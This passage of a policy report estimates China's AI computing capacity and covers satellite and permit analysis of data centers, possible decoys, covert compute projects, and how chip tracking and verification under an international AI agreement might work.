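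The dispute hardly matters for judging the balance between the two countries. McGuire calculates that Huawei produced less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5% if it made 800,000. Epoch AI expects the figure to be less than 4% in 2026. The dispute matters more for predicting what China could do if all foreign supplies stopped.

### How much does China have?

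An estimated 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e were inside China at the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of about 1.9 million. These totals add Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources. The high end is nearly twice the low end, which is a large uncertainty for measuring whether export controls work. The uncertainty is still small compared with the gap between the United States and China, since even 2.8 million H100e is only a little more than half of what Google alone owned.

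ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made its own count, and included capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of capacity | ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | About 400,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | About 710,000 (Huawei only) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Not counted |

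ChinaTalk's first three rows add up to 1.8 million, very close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of the same quantity. Including rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total measures something different from the top of Epoch AI's range, which covers only chips inside China.

A second ChinaTalk analyst started from demand, estimating how much computing China would need to train its models and serve their users. The two analysts worked separately, compared results only after finishing, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million. This is some evidence that neither missed an enormous stock of chips, because if a hidden stock were in regular use, estimated demand should have exceeded estimated supply, unless the owner also hid what the chips were used for. But the match could easily be luck, since ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within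 an order of magnitude.

H100e can also mislead even when the chip count is right, because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. H100e can also overstate Huawei's chips. On paper a 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs only 60% as well as an H100. A national total also reveals little about any one laboratory. DeepSeek's reported 20,000 chips, for example, would be about 1% of China's total.

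### Chips that China rents

More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is outside China. American rules let Chinese companies rent chips that they are not allowed to buy, so a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can train a model on the newest Nvidia hardware in a Malaysian data center. Those chips would never pass through Chinese customs, and a count by owner would attribute them to the company that rents them out, such as Oracle, rather than to the one using them.

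ChinaTalk estimated this capacity at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. It started from tenders, press reports and known projects in Southeast Asia, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity served Chinese companies. The providers know who pays them, although a customer could hide behind a shell company, so the US government could learn much more by requiring them to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

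Whether to count rented chips in an estimate of Chinese power depends on what the estimate is for. They help Chinese companies build better models now, but Washington could cut off access to them in a crisis, which it could not do with chips in Xinjiang. A ChinaTalk article doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between countries. One reader objected, reasonably, that distance should not prevent training. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can start the run from a laptop. The reader thought that China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

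### Official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for national computing capacity, but a total in operations per second means little unless the reader knows which number format it uses. A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and only 67 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

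The same reader pointed ChinaTalk to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. The speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit numbers, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, near the bottom of the range for chips inside China. In that case, dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly give 800,000, and dividing by its 32-bit speed would wrongly give about 24 million, more than Epoch AI's total for the whole world.

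Comparing two official figures can be just as misleading. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's target for national computing capacity in 2025 as 300 exaflops, or 300,000 petaflops, in 32-bit format. The figure in the speech is about five times as large, but the two numbers probably use different formats and cover different sets of machines, so they do not show whether China met its target.

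## What do satellite images and power use show about a data center?

Satellite images can help show where chips are and whether they are switched on, because a large data center needs a lot of outdoor equipment. A national count of chips doesn't provide this information. The images are also cheap by the standards of intelligence work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites provide blurrier ones for free.

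### Finding a site

Epoch AI has published the most detailed account of how to read these images. Its analysts usually start with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, the *New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and recognized them because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they came across an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

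From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, but three features together usually distinguish it. Cooling units, rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the electrical grid. In the United States, the substation is an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

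The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary to notice unless you already know where they are. The images are therefore much better for measuring a site that someone has mentioned than for finding one its owner has kept secret.

Permits can add details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the permit can be used to estimate how much power the site will use. This estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much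 less backup. Permits are most useful for predicting what a company will build, since satellites can photograph only what already exists. But not every local government puts its permits online, and rules outside the United States vary widely.

### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit covers. To count the fans, analysts need very sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. They then calculate computing capacity in three steps:

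1. IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
3. H100e = number of chips × operations per second of each chip ÷ operations per second of an H100

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. The server overhead covers the parts of each AI server other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and networking. The IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building.

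Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from this the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is then 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the estimate from the photograph. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 watts in total for every watt of IT power. The cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total power, so 210.5 MW of cooling would support roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

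xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates the other two steps. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a securities filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for the size of the first group of chips there: about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone. With its standard IT overhead of 1.14, the IT power is 239 MW, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Each chip is as fast as about 2.5 H100s, so the group comes to 278,000 H100e.

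The images can also be checked against this filing. A photograph from September 2025 showed 121 chillers at the site, which Epoch AI judged enough for about 200 MW, 16% less than 239 MW. Epoch AI's notes, as quoted by 404 Media in 2025, had taken the figure of 110,000 chips partly from Elon Musk's posts, so its success with the chip count was not independent.

Analysts usually don't know which chips a data center contains. In those cases, Epoch AI assumes that a building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, based on Epoch AI's own estimates of who owns which chips. The resulting H100e estimate therefore depends on those ownership estimates, while an estimate of IT power from images is largely independent of them.

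### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has shown that images reveal more about a data center's power consumption than Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024. Heim and Pilz also argued that images reveal little about the number and type of a site's chips. Epoch AI finds that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 200 MW, there is an 80% chance that the real figure is between about 143 and 280 MW. In the two cases where it learned a site's actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, where it had only another estimate for comparison, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

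Analysts make much bigger errors when they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat for their size. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts can't use the model to measure them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

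Combining several sources can reduce the error in a power estimate. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, including the substations, the cooling equipment, the gas turbines and direct reports of the site's power. These produced estimates of 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Sharp images are also infrequent, so the estimates can be out of date. Epoch AI notes that a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time an image or permit shows that it has passed 1 GW. Predictions are even less reliable. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power by the following July. A year later, Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636 MW of IT power, which is less than 1 GW of total power even with a generous allowance for overhead, and Meta's Ohio site was not among the five largest. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW about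 four months later than predicted. A rival that used these forecasts would have expected American companies to expand faster than they did.

Public coverage of AI data centers has improved quickly. Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity by mid-September 2026. By early December the estimate was 46%, though still very uncertain. Most of the sites are still American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad for balance. Public coverage therefore remains among the thinnest in China, the country American analysts most want to see.

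### Power is not computing capacity

The best-studied Chinese site is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings there. The northern group has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so they concluded that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. Counting buildings alone would have overestimated the site's AI computing capacity.

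Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades moved in between. Three of the four densely cooled buildings showed some sign of operation, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to open by December 2026.

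The cooling equipment on these four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, but the racks inside may not be full. Photographs can't show how full they are, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses an occupancy rate of about 76% from a report on the whole Horinger area. This leaves 170 MW for the three buildings in operation. From Huawei's estimated sales, Cottier and Bye infer that these three contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

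The table compares Horinger with the three largest American sites by computing capacity. Epoch AI published the American figures in late November 2026.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

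Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per watt. Someone who assumed it held Nvidia's newest chips would have estimated its capacity at about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the actual estimate. The same mistake is possible in the United States, where Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing capacity.

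The comparison holds despite the uncertainty about Horinger, since even 141,000 H100e would be only 13% of Colossus 2. It is harder to say how typical Horinger is of data centers in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center regions, studied several of the leading candidates in depth, and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of this size would hold about 250,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of what was probably inside China at the end of 2025. Most of China's AI chips must be in other buildings, many of which are probably smaller and harder to recognize.

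Chinese announcements give a very different impression. In August 2026, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the energy company Envision had opened the "world's largest single AI computing facility", also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. That would be about twice the power of the largest site in Epoch AI's database. But much of the planned capacity may not have been built yet, and the Chinese state owns the newspaper. Cottier and Bye don't mention the campus, perhaps because they didn't examine it or because little of it was in use. Counting its cooling units could largely settle how much capacity has been built.

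### Checking what owners announce

American owners exaggerate too, and satellite images have shown this for several of them. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale computing cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment and found only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for the 550,000 chips Musk had advertised, even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. From later images, it estimated IT power at 490 MW in early April, far below Musk's 1.5 GW, and 946 MW by mid-June, close to its own forecast.

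The Federation of American Scientists found a similar exaggeration at a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirms this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

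xAI was seeking permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but a photograph taken from an airplane in March 2025 showed 35. The city's mayor said only 15 were running and the rest were in storage. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that had commissioned the flight, then released thermal images showing 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

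In Southaven, Mississippi, xAI has installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Campaigners who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI had argued that it needed no permits because the turbines were temporary, but the Environmental Protection Agency rejected that in January, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale* (2026). An analyst who relied on permits would have underestimated the power available to xAI. Permits can also lead to overestimates, because companies often build later than planned or not at all.

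Commercial analysts now look for such delays systematically. SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis, records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then uses the history of similar projects to predict when a site will open. In April 2026, the *Financial Times* used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of American data centers due that year might be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax also found that builders had not yet started on 60% of the projects due in 2027. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that four companies told the newspaper their projects were on schedule. At least some of the owners' dates look impossible. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes a building due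 to open in June 2026 whose shell was still going up in late April, and predicts it will open in April 2027.

Some claims of delay are unsound. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) report that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. The research firm Sightline, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), found only 5 GW under construction for 2026. Sightline's figures were also the source of a widely repeated claim that half of that year's American capacity would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros think this claim gives too much weight to speculative projects, such as a 5 GW campus that a developer announced in Texas, where images show no work on the site.

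Requests for electricity are an equally poor guide to what companies will build. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, mostly from data centers, although the state's record demand is about 85 GW. New requests slowed after Texas began to require a fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controlled a site. These modest requirements deter some developers who don't mean to build.

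### Is the building running?

Analysts can agree that a data center exists but disagree about whether it is in use. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded from the rooftop chillers of a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that its first 25 MW had been ready in October 2025 and the full 50 MW by January or February. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over the building on March 9, when all the cooling units were in place but cold.

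The two findings may be compatible, because a builder can hand over a finished hall before the customer installs its servers. SynMax's evidence is better for judging whether the chips were working that day, though it comes from a single flight. Both firms sell their analysis and have an interest in appearing better informed than the rest of the market.

A foreign government can observe a rival's data center more easily with infrared satellites than with drones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center might stand out because its temperature stays nearly constant day and night. Until recently, commercial thermal images were too coarse to show much detail. HotSat-2, a British company's satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks would probably be enough to show useful features of buildings. According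 to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, researchers at Arizona State University found that air downwind of data centers near Phoenix was on average 0.7 to 0.9 degrees Celsius warmer than air upwind, a difference they could detect up to about 540 meters away.

Electricity records would show how heavily a site is used, if an observer could get them. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw on average 60% to 80% of their capacity. An ordinary office uses much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays fairly flat. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that bitcoin mines have the same flat demand, and that American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest draw up to 500 MW, more than Horinger.

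### What no image shows

Heat and power use don't reveal who is using the chips. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of the original Colossus. The site's 276,000 H100e moved from one frontier developer to a competitor, and the buildings looked the same afterwards. Analysts learned of the change because the companies disclosed it, but two governments could keep a similar arrangement secret.

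Satellite images reveal little about what a data center's chips are doing, because the chips heat up whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably goes to something other than frontier AI. A new gigawatt site is therefore not evidence that its owner is about to train a much larger model.

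A detailed record of power use might distinguish training from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips work and pause together. Meta's engineers reported that this made a site's power use jump by tens of megawatts when they trained Llama 3. When a data center serves customers, its power use rises and falls with demand over the day. An observer would need a meter on the power line to detect these patterns, because satellites pass over too rarely. The owner could also hide them by running other work during the pauses or using batteries.

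### Could a state build decoys?

A government might want a rival to overestimate its AI capacity, perhaps to deter an attack or to draw one away from its real data centers. The cheapest decoy would be an empty shell with imitation cooling units. Small motors could turn the fans and produce the colored ghosts that Cottier and Bye took as a sign of operation. But a thermal image would expose the decoy, just as one showed that the finished building in Vineland was cold.

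A more convincing decoy would have real cooling equipment and a real connection to the grid. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the land, buildings and utility works. A gigawatt site without chips would therefore cost about $12 billion, and one the size of Horinger about $2 billion. The owner could fill it with electric heaters. At $50 per megawatt-hour, running a gigawatt of heaters all year would cost around $440 million, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

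Cooling equipment limits how many powerful chips a building can run, but a building with plenty of cooling may contain chips, heaters or nothing. Even so, a decoy that costs a third as much as a real data center would be an odd purchase for a government short of computing capacity, unless the deception is worth more to it than the real chips it could have bought with the money.

A state could mislead more cheaply by putting a bitcoin mine inside a building designed to look like an AI data center. The mine would produce real heat and earn back some of its costs. It could also fill a real data center with old chips and let foreign analysts assume they were new. Analysts using satellite images would then get the data center's power use roughly right but greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

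Chip counts limit all these tricks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that the buildings running at Horinger use about 105,000. If nine more sites of that size had appeared by August, all giving off heat and apparently full of 910Cs, they would have needed more of these chips than Huawei had sold. An analyst would then know that some of the sites contained something else, though in China that might be smuggled Nvidia chips rather than heaters.

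## Could a large AI project be hidden?

Decoys would make a rival look stronger than it is, but most governments would worry more about missing a covert project, which is a large AI effort whose owner hides its existence or scale from rivals. An analyst looking for one has to distinguish it from many ordinary data centers that nobody has listed.

404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. Epoch AI adds that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. These sites may be obscure without anyone hiding them.

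### How small can a site be before it blends in?

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how a data center's distinguishing features become less noticeable as it gets smaller. They assume each H100e uses about one kilowatt of power, and they compare each size of facility with the ordinary buildings around it.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Possible lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Some of the data centers in the next row |
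| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of other businesses |

A project with 10,000 H100e is most recognizable by its heavy cooling on a small building. The chips and their equipment fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those on a supermarket or a mid-size office. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-meter shipping container, cooled by a type of unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

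Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The counts of lookalikes come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They thought their figure for data centers above 10 MW was probably too low because it left out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves.

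The 10 MW threshold comes from one small test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that uses satellite images to identify which buildings are data centers. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be detected, since a program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

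They don't report how many larger sites the program saw, or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data center. The rate of such mistakes matters a lot for a search. If the program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a country with a million buildings of suitable size would produce 1,000 false leads, and someone would have to check each of them. This helps explain why satellite images are poor at finding unknown sites, and perhaps why Epoch AI worries about missing sites ten times as large as Clymer's limit.

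Cooling equipment is also a less dependable sign than the table suggests. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide the buildings.

The limit in H100e would also depend on the chips used. 10 MW of computing equipment provides about 12,000 H100e at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, but fewer than 5,000 at the ratio of Huawei's site in Horinger. For the same computing capacity, a Chinese project that had to use Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much power as one using Nvidia's, and so would be easier to spot. As chips become more efficient, though, more computing capacity will fit into buildings too small to stand out.

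### When the owner is trying to hide it

Deliberate concealment raises the size of project that could go undetected by a factor of ten or so. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. The top of that range is about the size of the cluster that trained Grok 4, so a rival could conceivably hide a project that would have been at the frontier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the evidence on concealment is thin and the uncertainty large.

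Chip sales also limit the size of a hidden cluster, which can't contain more chips than are missing from the sales records. By one estimate, thorough tracing would leave the equivalent of about a million H100s unaccounted for. This limit rules out very little, because that is almost as much computing power as Colossus 2 has. The estimate also leaves out chips sold in 2026.

Chip counts are even less useful for detecting a hidden cluster in China. The high and low estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100e, so a project of 100,000 H100e could exist without making any published total look wrong.

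Developers could build in unusual locations, but this isn't obviously practical on a large scale. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an AI computing center was operating about 30 yards underwater off the Chinese island of Hainan, though its existence was public knowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors could help confirm an underground site, but only if someone had already placed them nearby.

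A state also needs a reason to hide its project. Scher and Thiergart expect that, without restrictions on AI, developers will do their largest training runs in a few big data centers because that is the practical way to do them. A treaty banning such runs would give observers more access, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat a reason to hide. Fear of sabotage could give states a reason to hide even without a treaty. Until one of these motives becomes strong, a rival that finds no secret data centers in a country may find none because the country hasn't tried to build any.

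### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart think governments should focus on tracking chips, while still monitoring data centers, because small buildings are hard to find. Chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow, and AI rules can apply more directly to chips than to buildings. Scher and Thiergart also expect better training methods to let developers use many data centers as one.

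Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A more technical approach is to verify roughly where each chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. This works only if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against tampering. The United States could perhaps require this check on the chips it exports, but it couldn't add it to Huawei's chips without China's agreement.

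The most optimistic estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to control all AI chips jointly, and the group estimates that they would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calls this proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. Most existing chips are in giant data centers, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so this is a sympathetic account.

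The estimate assumes a scenario described in the group's supplement on covert projects. In that scenario, China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. That is an 80% interval, which implies roughly a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1.4%. The 98.5% is therefore closer to a cautious estimate than to a best guess, but only if the deal exists and both governments are as capable as the scenario requires.

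The supplement's percentages are shares of the world's capacity, so they don't support Alexander's further claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. China has only a small part of the world's capacity. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of that capacity was about 300,000 H100e, which would have been about 16% of China's total if all of it had been hidden there. The amounts also grow with the industry. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million, more than the highest estimate for the whole of China at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project still thinks a covert project of that relative size would need more than a decade to become decisive, because the open projects would be so much larger.

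Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing when there is no deal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is about 3% of the world total and twice the share that Plan A leaves untraced. The low end of its range, 290,000, is about 1.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because smugglers were evading American rules that China had never accepted, while under the deal Chinese officials would be expected to help find the chips. But a suspicious American government would doubt that they would help.

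Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust each other's first declaration of how many chips they have, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected the American and Chinese governments, which would be making those declarations, to be able to run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than anyone else.

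Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist yet, although in the scenario they cover nearly all the world's AI chips within about three years. But Friedman's main complaint is political, and Friedman accepts that large data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software development. The optimists and Friedman mostly agree about what satellites can detect, but they disagree about whether a rival would ever open its records, which the 98.5% depends on.

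Public analysts have traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to a named owner, but they often haven't identified the building that houses the chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but nobody has published an estimate of how much better.

### Training spread over many sites

A search for large data centers could miss a project that spreads its training across smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that a group of facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Each facility would draw around 5 MW, half the power at which Clymer's program was reliable. They conclude that inspectors enforcing a ban might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

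The same dispersal gives observers more chances to find something. If a search has only a 5% chance of finding each site, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 and a 99% chance of finding at least one of 100. But these figures assume that the search finds or misses each site independently. If all the sites look like the same kind of ordinary building, a search that can't recognize one as an AI site will miss them all. Finding one small site also wouldn't show that it belonged to a larger project.

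People may be the greater risk for a cheater. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of very small sites, each of which technicians would have to set up and maintain. It argues that a state could never be sure that none of those technicians would report the network. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A report is likely even if almost everyone is loyal. If 10,000 people are involved and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of reporting the network, the chance that somebody does is 63%. With 30,000 people it is 95%. The argument is weaker if the technicians don't know what the chips are for, because they would then have nothing to report.

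MIRI also relies on surprise inspections of suspicious sites and on tracking nearly all existing chips from the start of the treaty, so that few are left for a secret network. Both require an agreement, as does most of the protection for whistleblowers, since the treaty is supposed to give them a safe place to go. MIRI's argument is therefore good evidence that a treaty banning large training runs could be enforced against dispersed projects, but much weaker evidence that a rival could detect such projects now.

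### Combining methods

No single method covers every size of site, so most writers want to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" for checking on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three monitor the chips through built-in security features, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements because they consider them less robust.

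Baker and colleagues describe only the intelligence work as something a state might manage alone, and they call its effectiveness unclear. A government could also encourage whistleblowers in a rival country without that country's permission, at some risk to the whistleblowers. The three chip layers require someone to install equipment or change the chips, and much of the technology isn't ready. Wasil and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), separating methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellites, from those that need its approval or special rules about hardware, such as inspections.

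A treaty's monitoring devices can't collect data from a chip that inspectors have never found. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centers and checking how known ones are used as separate tasks, and a treaty would have to succeed at both.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The more reliably a search finds real projects and avoids false alarms, the more its result should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an American agency thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a covert project. Its search would find such a project 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

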